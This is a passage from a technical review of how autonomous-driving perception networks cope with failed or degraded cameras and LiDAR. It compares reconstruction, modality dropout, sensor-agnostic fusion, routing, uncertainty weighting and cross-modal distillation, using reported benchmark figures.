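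Without the rear camera, SurroundOcc's IoU, which measures only whether the network marks the right voxels as occupied, was 23.5%. M²-Occ raised it to 27.9%, but raised mIoU, which also scores the voxels' labels, by only 0.8 points. With one camera missing on average, reconstruction raised IoU from 27.7% to 29.7%, and the prototypes added less than 0.1 points. The prototypes improved the labels more, contributing 0.5 of the 1.3 points gained in mIoU.

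It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the two modules. Lin and colleagues write that they hid random views in training and applied this strategy "to both baselines". This could mean that the unmodified SurroundOcc and TPVFormer were also trained with hidden views, which would make the comparison fair, or that only the versions with M²-Occ added were. The step-by-step comparison doesn't resolve this, because it goes straight from the unmodified network to the one with reconstruction. In M-BEV, training with hidden views gave most of the gain on its own, so the same could be true here.

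Rebuilding views also adds processing time. On the researchers' graphics card, a frame took 0.50 s without M²-Occ, 0.77 s with one view to rebuild and 1.25 s with five, because the module rebuilds missing views one at a time. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 2.7 m in the 0.27 s added by one missing view.

### Pedestrians and traffic cones

When the rear camera was missing, rebuilding its view improved results most for extended surfaces. Compared with leaving the gap unfilled, rebuilding raised IoU for drivable ground from 28.1% to 34.2%, but lowered it from 8.7% to 6.0% for pedestrians and from 7.4% to 5.5% for traffic cones.

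Lin and colleagues suggest that the copied edges lack the resolution for small or distant objects and that reconstruction loses fine detail. The squared error itself also works against rare objects. Suppose that the working cameras leave a 5% chance that a pedestrian is standing at some point in the gap. If **p** stands for the features of a pedestrian and **q** for those of empty pavement, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is

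**u** = 0.05 **p** + 0.95 **q**

The decoder therefore learns to produce something very close to empty pavement, whether or not a pedestrian is there. The road surface continues across the gap in nearly every scene, so the same rule gives road features close to the true ones.

With all six cameras working, the TPVFormer results show much higher IoU for small objects, rising from 19.6% to 28.9% for pedestrians and from 20.0% to 32.9% for motorcycles. Lin and colleagues suggest that reconstruction suits that network's internal representation. But M²-Occ has no view to rebuild when every camera works, so the increase must come from the prototypes or from differences in training.

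The drop in score when a camera fails is a fairer measure of recovery. Without the rear camera, pedestrian IoU dropped by 2.5 points in the original TPVFormer and by 2.2 points with M²-Occ. The difference was much larger for some side cameras. When the rear-left camera failed, pedestrian IoU fell from 19.6% to 7.2% in the original, but only from 28.9% to 23.1% with M²-Occ. Across all categories and all six cameras, though, losing one camera lowered voxel-level mIoU by 5.7 points in the original and 5.1 with M²-Occ. M²-Occ already had most of its advantage over the original TPVFormer before any camera failed.

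### Correcting the shared map

*SafeMap* (Hao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) added a second point at which to correct for the missing camera view. It maps the road as the vehicle drives, drawing lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries as lines. A line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one, and the mAP averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m.

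SafeMap first rebuilds the missing view's features from all the remaining cameras. It arranges their views in a panorama by distance from the gap, with the closest neighbours at the centre, and samples features at points scattered around that centre. The network learns to shift these points to more useful places. The closest neighbours therefore have most of the influence, but the opposite camera can still contribute.

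The second repair happens in the bird's-eye view. During training, SafeMap computes one top-down feature map from all the cameras and another from the incomplete set, and penalises the squared difference between them. The network thus learns to make its incomplete map resemble the complete one. This is a form of distillation, in which one network output serves as the model for another, and it requires no additional step at run time. With L_map as the penalty for wrongly drawn lines, the total is

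L = L_map + 0.05 L_rec + 5 L_cor

where L_rec is the error of the rebuilt view and L_cor the error of the top-down map.

SafeMap extends the map-drawing network MapTR and raised its mAP without the rear camera from 28.5% to 40.5%. Averaged over the six possible failures, MapTR scored 39.9%. Adding either view reconstruction or map correction alone raised this to 46.5%, and using both gave 47.3%. With map correction already in place, rebuilding the view added only 0.8 points, even less than in M-BEV.

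The two repairs are very different but give equal results, which may be because both expose the network to missing views in training. The 39.9% baseline seems to have had no such exposure, since it equals the average score of the ordinary MapTR. Hao and colleagues didn't report masked training without either repair, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the masking alone.

They showed that a bad filling can be worse than none. With the map correction in place, replacing the missing view with the plain average of all the others lowered the mAP from 46.5% to 39.9%.

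Two studies disagree about which views to use. In M-BEV, Chen and colleagues found that copying from the two neighbours gave better detection than drawing on all the views, by about 0.7 points on average. Hao and colleagues tested the neighbours-only approach on mapping and found that their own version, which uses all the views, did better. The difference in tasks may explain this, since seeing the road ahead of the car helps in mapping the road behind it, whereas seeing a pedestrian in front is almost no help in detecting pedestrians behind.

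### When several cameras fail

With five of six cameras gone, three of the missing views have no working neighbour, so their edges have no measured content to copy. M²-Occ and SafeMap behave quite differently under these conditions. In each cell of the table, the first figure belongs to the unmodified network (SurroundOcc or MapTR) and the second to the same network with the repair:

| Missing cameras | M²-Occ, occupied space (IoU) | M²-Occ, categories (mIoU) | SafeMap, road lines (mAP) |
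|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 → 29.8% | 15.0 → 16.3% | 39.9 → 47.3% |
| 3 | 20.0 → 26.2% | 10.0 → 11.7% | 19.5 → 22.8% |
| 5 | 13.6 → 20.2% | 4.5 → 5.5% | 4.0 → 6.0% |

M²-Occ's gain in occupied space grows from 2 to almost 7 points, which Lin and colleagues present as increasing robustness, but its gain in categories stays between 1 and 2 points. With five cameras missing, it keeps about two thirds of SurroundOcc's original IoU of 31.2% but only a third of the original mIoU of 17.2%. It can still mark plausible amounts of ground and walls as occupied, because most streets have them in similar places, but it recovers little information about what is at each location.

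Guessing a typical layout helps less in SafeMap's task, because a predicted lane divider counts only if it is within 1.5 m of the real one. SafeMap's gain shrinks from more than 7 points to 2, and with one working camera its map is close to useless. An increase in overlap with free or occupied space can therefore come largely from knowing what streets usually look like, so it doesn't show that the prediction is right for a particular street.

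### Using only the views that remain

A system can also leave the missing view unfilled and make better use of the working cameras. *FlexMap* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a map-drawing network that takes any set of views and needs no calibration data. It relies on VGGT, a network pretrained to infer three-dimensional structure from images alone. FlexMap exchanges information between the available views, then draws a separate map for each. If a camera drops out, the network processes fewer images and draws fewer maps.

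In Wang and colleagues' evaluation on nuScenes, the model's mAP was 45.3% with the front camera alone and 44.8% with all six. They score each map only within the field of view of the cameras used, so the front-camera score excludes the area behind the car and doesn't show that the other five cameras are unnecessary. SafeMap's scores cover the car's whole surroundings, including the area the missing camera would have seen, so they can't be compared with these.

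FlexMap did better than the conventional networks when those networks had to estimate where their cameras pointed. Given the correct calibration, the five conventional networks scored between 53% and 63% with all six cameras, well above FlexMap, but between 27% and 41% with only the front camera, below FlexMap. FlexMap's advantage with the front camera again includes the benefit of training with varying sets of views, because the conventional networks kept the weights from their ordinary training.

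When cameras fail, detection can depend heavily on how well the detector uses the remaining images. *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026) tests detection on a car with two front cameras and wide-angle fisheye cameras at the sides. When both front cameras failed, an ordinary PETR detector scored an mAP of 3.9%. A version adapted to fisheye distortion scored 17.5% from the same images, without rebuilding the missing views. The two front cameras' views overlapped strongly, but detection benefited little from this redundancy.

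### Satellite images and earlier frames

The 70° behind the car needs a source that has actually recorded it. For roads, a satellite image can serve. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, store satellite images in advance and fuse them with the camera features in the bird's-eye view. Separate parts of the network predict the road layout from the cameras and from the satellite image. At each point of the map, the confidence *r* of each prediction sets the weight of its source:

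**F** = (r_cam **F**_cam + r_sat **F**_sat) / (r_cam + r_sat + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. If the cameras go black and their confidence falls towards zero, **F** approaches the satellite features without any special rule for failures. The mAP for road lines was 47.3% with all cameras, 44.2% without the front one, 42.6% without the three front ones and 40.1% with none. The mAP of MapTracker, which uses only cameras, fell from 40.3% to 0.1%.

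In this comparison, only ReSMap was trained with randomly suppressed features, so the gap between it and the other models is partly due to that training. Its 40.1% without any camera still can't come from rebuilding views from their neighbours, since no neighbours are left. Kim and colleagues also tested it in places absent from the training drives. The usual nuScenes split doesn't ensure this, so a network tested on it may be partly reproducing a street from the training data when it appears to infer it.

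The satellite image is out of date if the lanes have been repainted since it was taken, and it misleads the system if the car's position estimate is wrong. It also doesn't show the cars and pedestrians currently on the road.

For those, the last images before the failure are more useful. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the current bird's-eye view from the previous one and the car's own movement. It then uses this prediction to select consistent information from the damaged current view. On Philion and Fidler's network, the IoU for vehicles was 33.0% with intact images and averaged 10.1% with one, two or four dead cameras. RESBev raised that average to 28.3%.

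The score stayed between 28.3% and 28.4% for fog, snow, darkness and lost frames, so the system evidently relied mainly on its prediction and took little from the damaged images. In a separate test with noisy images, a version that ignored the current images scored 30.1%, compared with about 20% to 22% for two common ways of mixing old and new features. ReSMap had the same problem with mixing. A version that also kept a memory of earlier camera features did better with intact cameras, at 54.9%, but fell to 32.9% with no working cameras because the black images contaminated the memory.

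A model's memory of earlier frames also becomes outdated. Zhuo and colleagues ran RESBev for 50 steps on sequences in which every frame had lost some views, and the IoU stayed at about 28%. However, the test picks the affected views at random. If it picks them anew for each frame, every camera occasionally provides a new image to update the memory, which would not happen with a cut cable.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict sudden events such as a car driving into the scene. If a car approaches from directly behind after the rear camera has failed, it appears in none of the earlier frames, and it enters the neighbouring views only when it reaches one of the 20° overlaps. Until then, only another kind of sensor, such as radar or LiDAR, can detect it.

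## Replacing a sensor of another kind, or working without it

A LiDAR can locate a car approaching from behind but can't detect its flashing indicator, while a camera shows the car and the indicator but doesn't measure the distance. Each sensor can partly replace the other, but not to the same degree.

### Appearance and distance

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) switched off each modality in turn in a camera-LiDAR detector. On nuScenes, the detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. If the full score was the 74.9% mAP reported for the validation set, the reduced scores were about 64% and 50% mAP. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper's tables give two very different position errors for the same model on the same data, 0.62 m and 0.22 m.

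The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap. If a camera shows a car 40 m away and the system overestimates its distance by 6%, the box is 2.4 m too far back. It then fails three of the four distance thresholds in mAP, even though the system recognised the car. A LiDAR-only system must instead recognise objects without seeing colour or texture. This is manageable for the ten nuScenes categories, since a bus, a pedestrian and a traffic cone differ in size and outline.

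Cameras matter more at long range, where LiDAR points are sparse. According to Narayanan and colleagues, adding cameras to BEVFusion's LiDAR raised mAP by 1.4 points within 20 m of the car and by 7.3 points beyond 30 m. They also tested MambaFusion on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with artificially corrupted data. Gaussian noise lowered mAP by 0.3 points when added to the images and by 12.4 points when added to the LiDAR data.

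### Four ways to handle a missing modality

If the LiDAR stops and the cameras keep working, the layers that produce the boxes can receive four different things:

| Mechanism | Input to the detection layers | Filled-in LiDAR output? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Camera features and a computed substitute for the LiDAR features | Yes |
| Modality dropout in training | Camera features and a blank | No |
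| Fusion that accepts any subset of sensors | Camera features alone, in the format of the fused features | No |
| Routing | For each object, the features of the branch that the system selects | Not if it selects the camera branch |

Even when a system does not fill in the missing LiDAR output, the distance in a camera-only box is still an estimate. A planner that normally receives distances with LiDAR accuracy needs a signal that the LiDAR has failed.

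### Reconstructing the features

Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, add a reconstruction module to finished detectors without retraining them. The module stores the features of each sensor's last six frames. When a LiDAR frame is missing, attention layers use this memory to predict how the features have changed since the last frame. ModalPatch adds the predicted change Δ**F** to the previous features:

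**F̂**_t = **F**_(t−1) + Δ**F**

The substitute so far comes only from past LiDAR data. ModalPatch then refines it with the camera features. A small network estimates how uncertain the features are at each point, and the module gives less weight to uncertain points. The detector receives the refined substitute in place of the LiDAR features. The predicted features also go into the memory, so during a long failure the module increasingly bases new predictions on its earlier ones.

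Li and colleagues tested ModalPatch on the nuScenes validation set by dropping camera and LiDAR frames randomly and independently. With half of each sensor's frames missing, ModalPatch raised the mAP of CMT, a transformer-based detector, from 27.2% to 44.2%. BEVFusion gained much less, from 27.7% to 31.4%. Most of CMT's 17-point gain came from each sensor's own history (13.2 points) rather than from the exchange between sensors (3.8 points).

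These interruptions were also short. When each frame has a 50% chance of being lost, an outage lasts two frames on average, and all six stored frames are predictions only 1 time in 64. The results therefore provide little evidence about permanent LiDAR failure.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes a more direct form of cross-sensor reconstruction. During pretraining, the network learns to rebuild hidden features of one modality from the others. As with a missing camera view, the reconstruction can't add information about the scene.

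### Modality dropout

In modality dropout, engineers hide a whole sensor's features in randomly chosen training examples and leave the correct boxes unchanged. The network can reduce its error on those examples only by making better use of the other sensor. MambaFusion uses a dropout probability of 0.15. When a sensor is missing at run time, its features stay blank and the detection layers work from the rest, with no extra step.

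Narayanan and colleagues credit this training for MambaFusion's performance with a missing sensor, but they didn't report a version trained without it. MambaFusion also weights each sensor by its estimated reliability, so it is unclear how much of the 85.2% and 67.3% is due to dropout.

Dropout during training also has to include every sensor that might fail. Li and colleagues found that CMT scored 60.0% with only LiDAR but 0.26% with only cameras, even though no camera frames were missing. They attribute this to CMT's strong reliance on LiDAR. They also say that its training randomly masks camera inputs, which would prepare a network for losing its cameras but not its LiDAR.

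### Accepting any subset of sensors

BEVFusion stacks the camera and LiDAR grids, so its later layers are designed to take both. *MetaBEV* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) could still detect objects and draw maps when either the cameras or the LiDAR were absent. *UniBEV* (2023) builds the top-down features in the same way for both sensors and combines them by weighted averaging instead of stacking. The average has the same size whether it includes one sensor or two, so the later layers can process it in both cases.

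Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, applied a simpler version of this idea to BEVFusion. They gave both grids the same number of channels and used the following rule:

- With both sensors, **F** = (**F**_cam + **F**_lidar) / 2
- With LiDAR only, **F** = **F**_lidar
- With cameras only, **F** = **F**_cam

One set of layers processes **F** in all three cases. In training, every example appears three times, once with both sensors and once with each sensor alone. Essl and colleagues compared the mAP of three detectors on the nuScenes validation set:

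| Sensors available | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| LiDAR only | 56.4% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Cameras only | 1.1% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion lost 2.9 points and BEVFusion lost 10.5. Essl and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained the other layers for only three epochs, so the LiDAR features already contained the needed information, and much of BEVFusion's loss came from later layers that had never worked without camera input.

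Without LiDAR, SB-BEVFusion did much worse than UniBEV. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV converts images into the top-down grid better. Another reason may be that SB-BEVFusion's encoders were fixed, so its camera encoder couldn't adapt to working alone.

### Routing each object

The most useful sensor can differ between objects in the same frame. A distant pedestrian may return few LiDAR points but be recognisable in the image, while fog hides a nearby car from the camera but not completely from the LiDAR. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) therefore presents MoME, a detector with separate decoders for camera features, LiDAR features and both together. MoME represents each possible object as a vector, called an object query, and uses the features around each query to choose its decoder.

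Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, add information about the whole scene. Suppose a query stands for a possible car in fog:

1. A small transformer summarises the camera and LiDAR features of the frame in one vector. In training, this vector learns to match a text description of conditions such as the weather and time of day.
2. SARFusion projects the query's position into the camera features and the top-down LiDAR grid and collects the features nearby.
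3. A router turns the local features and the scene vector into three probabilities, for instance 0.2 for the camera branch, 0.7 for the LiDAR branch and 0.1 for the fused branch.
4. The LiDAR branch has the highest probability, so it alone decodes the query and produces the box.

The foggy image can influence the choice of branch, but the LiDAR branch doesn't use the image's features to calculate the box. The fused branch may handle another car in the same frame, combining camera and LiDAR data as usual.

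On intact nuScenes data, an ordinary detector with only the fused branch scored an mAP of 70.7%. Three branches without a router scored 52.4%, routing on local features raised this to 70.8%, and adding the scene vector raised it to 71.1%. Routing therefore improves very little on the ordinary detector while both sensors work, so its value depends on how much it helps with damaged data.

In the fog test of nuScenes-C, SARFusion scored 69.2%, 7.8 points above CMT (61.4%), the best competitor in Zhao and colleagues' table. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) gives CMT 66.3% in fog and MoME, which Zhao and colleagues' table leaves out, 67.9%. The real margin over earlier systems is therefore probably much smaller than 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues also trained with simulated damage and tested the separate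 components only on intact data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in fog comes from the routing. When one modality failed completely, the router sent most queries to the other modality's branch, but they don't report the resulting mAP.

### When a damaged sensor is worse than none

If the LiDAR places a car at 20 m and a faulty camera places it at 26 m, their average is 23 m. If the system had a signal that the camera was faulty, it could ignore the camera and use the LiDAR's 20 m. Feature fusion is more complicated than averaging, but false evidence can affect it in the same way.

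*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with panoptic segmentation, which assigns each LiDAR point a category and separates individual objects such as neighbouring cars. When the cameras worked, fusion found vehicles that a LiDAR-only network missed. After a camera failure, fusion did worse than LiDAR alone and missed objects that the LiDAR-only network had found.

The usual score for this task is panoptic quality (PQ). It matches predicted segments to real ones and divides the summed IoU of the matches by a count in which each unmatched segment has half weight:

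PQ = Σ IoU / (matches + ½ false segments + ½ missed segments)

In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can cost leading methods 5 to 16 points of PQ.

Dong and colleagues provide a direct comparison of damaged and blank images for object detection. They reran six published detectors on the nuScenes validation set with intact LiDAR data and damaged all six camera images in various ways. These are the mAP scores:

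| Detector | Intact | 60% covered | Very dark | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2% | 64.6% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| UniBEV | 65.3% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 56.7% |
| CMT | 70.1% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 62.0% |
| MoME | 72.1% | 64.1% | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| SparseFusion | 70.5% | 64.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9% | 59.5% | 58.8% | 53.7% |

To darken the images, the researchers raised each brightness value to the power of 5.5, which leaves a mid-grey pixel at about 2% of full brightness, and added noise. Four of the six detectors did worse with the dark images than with completely black ones. MoME lost 8 points with black images and 27 with dark ones. It had learned to work around a missing camera because its training included random sensor dropout, but dark, noisy images are a different input, and the router probably kept sending queries to branches that used them.

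But a damaged camera can still be better than none. All six detectors did better with partly covered images than with black ones, because the uncovered parts still showed the scene. MambaFusion lost almost none of its mAP when images were noisy, but about 15% of it without cameras. Switching off every damaged camera would therefore discard useful measurements.

Training a model to handle missing sensors may also do little to help it handle damaged ones. Essl and colleagues tested SB-BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, which adds fog, motion blur, misalignment and LiDAR beam loss to nuScenes at three severity levels. Across all 15 conditions, its NDS averaged 53.2%, compared with 52.7% for BEVFusion. SB-BEVFusion leaves out a sensor only when that sensor is known to be missing, so it gives damaged camera features the same weight as good LiDAR features.

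UP-Fuse reduces the weight of damaged camera features automatically. In training, it passes an image and a damaged copy through the same fixed encoder and measures the distance *d* between the two sets of features. A small network learns to predict *d* from the damaged copy alone, since no intact original will be available on the road. UP-Fuse converts the prediction into an uncertainty between 0 and 1:

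U = 1 − exp(−*d*)

It then adds the camera features to the LiDAR features with a weight of 1 − U:

**F** = **F**_lidar + Σ A (1 − U) **F**_cam

A is the attention weight, which depends on each camera feature's relevance to that location. If *d* is 0, the camera features keep their full weight. If *d* is 3, they keep 5% of it, and **F** is close to what the LiDAR alone would provide. Mohan reports that UP-Fuse lost 1.2 points of PQ under sensor failures, while IAL, a strong earlier method, lost about 5 points.

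The LiDAR features always enter at full strength, so this weighting does not protect against a faulty LiDAR. The small network learned from a chosen set of distortions, including changes in brightness, contrast and colour, so it may underestimate other kinds of damage.

Dong and colleagues instead repair the top-down features after fusion. Their module estimates which areas are unreliable and adds computed corrections there, so part of its output is filled in. It raised BEVFusion's mAP on the very dark images from 58.8% to 63.2%, slightly above the unrepaired detector's score with black images. They had trained the module on the same eight kinds of damage they used in this test. But it also helped on 200 frames from their own car, which had one camera and one LiDAR, raising mAP at night from 24.1% to 29.2% without further training.

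### Sensors that a network learns to neglect

A network can also make poor use of a sensor that works perfectly, if the sensor was weak early in training. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) showed this with two equally useful inputs. The researchers split small photographs into left and right halves, fed each half into its own set of layers, and added the resulting features before further layers classified the object in the picture.

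For the first part of training, they blurred one half by shrinking the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again to 32 by 32. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 180 epochs, but its final accuracy was still lower than without the early blur. The drop was larger the longer the blur had lasted, and larger in deeper networks.

To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers held one half of the image fixed, varied the other and measured how much each unit's output varied. If V_A is the variance caused by half A and V_B the variance caused by half B, the relative source variance is

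RSV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to A, −1 means it responds only to B, and 0 means it responds equally to both. When one half had been blurred for long enough, the units in the last layer before classification responded only to the half that had always been sharp, even though the other half was sharp by then too.

A simplified mathematical model suggests how this happens. In a linear network with a single layer, the weight *w* between a sensor and an output changes in proportion to

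*c* − *w*

where *c* is the correlation between that sensor and the output. No other sensor appears in the expression, so each weight develops independently. With two layers, all sensors share the second layer, and what the network learns from one affects how it learns from the others. In one example, removing a sensor delayed learning from another sensor that was still working. Linear networks eventually recover from such a delay, but Kleinman and colleagues found that ordinary nonlinear networks may not.

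Mild dropout didn't solve the problem: when the researchers repeated the blur experiment and hid each half at random with a probability of 0.1 during training, the units became about as one-sided as before. In another experiment, a transformer received two frames from the same video with three quarters of the image patches hidden and had to reconstruct the missing patches, which encouraged it to use each frame to fill gaps in the other. This worked better, and networks trained this way were much less sensitive to a temporary disturbance. Reconstruction can therefore be useful in training even if the finished system never uses a filled-in output.

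Kleinman and colleagues suggest that pretraining on one modality and later adding separately pretrained encoders for others could cause the same neglect. A camera-LiDAR detector built this way might miss information that only the two sensors together provide. They didn't test such a detector, and they deliberately used inputs of equal quality. With real cameras and LiDAR, it would be hard to tell whether a network neglects the camera because of its early training or because the LiDAR is better at locating objects.

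## How a sensor takes over categories from other sensors

The training that lets camera C's network label grey images "red" without A and B is useful whenever one sensor has plenty of labelled data and another has little or none. For example, people have labelled far more colour photographs than thermal images. If both sensors record the same scenes at the same time, a network for the labelled sensor (the teacher) can supply the training signal for a network on the other sensor (the student). At run time, the student works without the teacher, using only its own sensor's measurements. But its categories still come from the teacher, and they don't always match what the student's sensor can measure.

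### Detections as labels

The simplest method uses the teacher's detections as labels. A camera detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a category and a confidence score. Engineers discard the boxes with low confidence and train a LiDAR network on the rest as if people had drawn them.

The student can become more accurate than its labels, depending on what kind of errors the teacher makes. Suppose the teacher gives an object's distance as y + e, where y is the true distance and e is the error. With unlimited data and a squared-error penalty, the student's best answer to a reading x is

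E[y | x] + E[e | x]

When a LiDAR network is trained on a camera detector's labels, label errors unrelated to the LiDAR input average out, but errors that the input predicts remain. If the camera detector places every lorry 5% too far away, the LiDAR network learns to recognise lorries and place them 5% too far away, even though its own points give the right distance. If the camera detector always labels trams as buses, the LiDAR network learns to do the same. An attacker who controls the camera detector could plant such a rule.

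In a Delft thesis, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Yang (2026) tested copied labels on nuScenes after cutting the LiDAR from 32 beams to 8, as if a cheaper scanner had replaced it. The UniBEV detector's LiDAR-only mAP fell from 58.2% to 17.6%, well below the cameras' 35.0%, so the cameras were now the better source of labels. Yang retrained the LiDAR encoder on the cameras' boxes and left the later layers unchanged. This raised mAP to 19.9% with LiDAR alone, and from 39.1% to 43.1% with both sensors.

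The retrained network found more objects but placed them less precisely. The average position error of its matched boxes rose from 0.44 m to 0.61 m. Part of the increase may be because the newly found objects are harder to place, but precise detections also became rarer. For cars, pedestrians, barriers and motorcycles, average precision rose from 33% to 42% when a detection could be up to 4 m off, but fell from 20% to 15% when it had to be within 0.5 m. Yang's feature maps show the cameras' evidence for an object smeared along the line of sight, and the LiDAR network probably learned some of that imprecision.

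These results may still overstate how well copied labels work. The camera detector had trained on human labels for the same recordings it later labelled, so its boxes were probably more accurate than they would be on new streets.

### Distillation and modality hallucination

A box with a category leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Knowledge distillation passes on more, because the student imitates the teacher's full output. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, write the training objective as

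L = ρ L_task + (1 − ρ) L_KD

L_task compares the student's answer with a human label, and L_KD compares it with the teacher's answer. If the teacher gives category *k* the probability p_k and the student gives it q_k, then

L_KD = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

In cross-modal distillation, a teacher model and a student model receive different sensors' recordings of the same scene, and the student learns to match the teacher's category probabilities. If the teacher rates a vehicle as 80% lorry and 20% bus, the student learns that it is probably a lorry and also how much it resembles a bus. The student needs no human labels when ρ, their weight in the training loss, is zero.

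The student can also imitate the teacher's internal features. In *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015) used features learned from labelled colour images to train networks for unlabelled depth images and for optical flow, which records how each point moves between frames. They also recommend the method as pretraining for a new sensor with only a few labels.

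Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell (2016), in *Learning with Side Information through Modality Hallucination*, had a different aim. They wanted a detector that would receive only colour images at run time to benefit from depth images during training. One of its networks computes, from a colour image, the features that a depth image would have produced. Training takes three steps:

1. A colour network and a depth network learn separately to detect objects in labelled pairs of colour and depth images.
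2. A third network, the hallucination network, starts with a copy of the depth network's weights but receives the colour image.
3. All three networks train together. The depth network's layers stay fixed up to the layer that the hallucination network imitates, so the target doesn't move.

The imitation penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of features **A**, after a function σ has squeezed each value into the range from 0 to 1:

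L_hall = ‖σ(**A**_depth) − σ(**A**_hall)‖²

The full objective adds penalties for wrong categories and badly placed boxes. Both apply to each of the three networks, to the colour and depth networks together, and to the colour and hallucination networks together:

L = γ L_hall + 0.5 Σ L_box + Σ L_category

Hoffman and colleagues choose γ, the weight on the imitation penalty, so that this penalty contributes about ten times as much to the training loss as any other single penalty. At run time, the colour image passes through both the colour network and the hallucination network, and the detector averages their scores.

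The method was tested on NYUD2, a set of 1,449 labelled pairs of indoor colour and depth images. With AlexNet, an early image network, adding the hallucination network raised the colour-only detector's mAP from 26.6% to 30.5%. But two ordinary colour networks together scored 29.0%, so most of the gain came from having a second network and only 1.5 points from depth. Detectors that used a real depth sensor at run time scored between 41% and 47%, though they also differed in other ways.

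The gain depended on which layer the network imitated. On the validation images, the colour-only detector scored 20.6%. Imitating the features after the last convolutional stage raised this to 24.2%, but imitating the next layer gave 20.4%. Hoffman and colleagues also estimated a whole depth image from the colour image and gave it to a detector for colour and depth. This scored about 22%, compared with 27% for colour alone. They hadn't retrained the detector on estimated depth, so this is another case of a predictor performing badly on good estimates it wasn't trained on.

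The hallucination network learned from the depth sensor how to find shape cues, such as shading and perspective, that the colour image already contained. It did not take over any categories from that sensor, because it had human labels for all of them.

### Mapped features or copied labels

Yang also tested feature imitation on the 8-beam LiDAR. One network learned to convert camera features into the features of the intact 32-beam LiDAR, using the shared bird's-eye view. The LiDAR encoder was then trained on 8-beam data to reproduce the converted features. With LiDAR alone, mAP rose from 17.6% to 18.6%, compared with 19.9% for copied boxes. With both sensors, mAP fell from 39.1% to 36.8%, whereas copied boxes had raised it to 43.1%.

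The converted features already located objects imprecisely. On the same four categories, their average precision was 70% with the 4 m limit, not far below the 79% of real LiDAR features, but only 11% with the 0.5 m limit, where real LiDAR features reached 63%. The squared error weights every grid cell equally, and most cells contain no object. A converter can therefore reproduce most of the map well and still blur the few cells that determine where a box goes. Training on copied boxes penalises misplaced boxes directly, but the copied boxes come from the camera and are themselves imprecise.

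The version with copied labels was trained with a learning rate 20 times as high, which may explain part of its lead. Feature mapping had a slightly smaller position error, 0.58 m against 0.61 m.

Hoffman and colleagues benefited from imitating features, but their network also learned from human labels throughout training, so it could correct imitation that harmed detection. Yang's encoder learned only from the converted features. M-BEV's reconstruction likewise helped only once the detector had also trained on its own task. The available results therefore support using mapped features to supplement labels, and using copied labels when the student has no others. Yang suggests combining mapped features with copied labels but didn't test this. Feature imitation can also be useful when the teacher has good general features but no detector for the required categories, because the student can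 learn the features first and the categories later from a few labels.

### Categories by name

A student distilled from a detector is limited to the detector's categories, whereas a shared embedding lets the user name a category after training. An embedding represents each input as a vector, and a shared one gives similar vectors to inputs that belong together, even if they come from different sensors.

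ImageBind, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, is the best-known early system of this type for many sensors. It builds on networks that already place photographs near their captions, and trains further encoders for depth, thermal images, sound and motion to place their recordings near photographs of the same scene. If **q** is the vector of a thermal image, **k** that of the matching photograph and **k**_j those of all photographs in the training batch, the penalty is

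−log [ exp(**q** · **k** / τ) / Σ_j exp(**q** · **k**_j / τ) ]

The loss is small when **q** resembles its own photograph much more than the others, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences count. Training therefore places thermal images of people near photographs of people, which are already near the words "a person". To classify a new thermal image, the system compares its vector with the vectors of several category names and picks the closest. This requires no labeled thermal images.

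Photographs connect each sensor to the names, so they also limit what the names can express. Two parked cars may look alike in photographs although one has a warm engine. The thermal camera measures that difference, but the penalty does little to make its encoder preserve it, so a search for "a car with a warm engine" might fail. Grey images of traffic signals have the opposite problem. They don't record colour, but training still moves them towards photographs of red signals, and so towards the word "red", using whatever cues they contain.

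### Training on signals that the sensor never recorded

Sometimes a sensor has no recordings of a category because it was broken or not installed when the objects were there. Recordings from the other sensors can then replace its missing training data.

Tatiya and Sinapov, in *Sensorimotor Cross-Perception Knowledge Transfer for Grounded Category Recognition*, tested this with data from a robot that had performed nine actions, such as lifting, shaking and crushing, on 100 objects in 20 categories. The robot had recorded images, sound, vibration and the forces on its arm. The researchers assumed that all sensors worked for 15 categories and that one failed for the other five. They used data from the 15 categories to train a network to predict the failed sensor's signals from those of the other sensors. The network then predicted what the failed sensor would have recorded for objects in the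 remaining five categories, and the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on these predictions and their category labels. For the test, they assumed that the sensor worked again and had the classifier sort its real signals from new objects into the five categories. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

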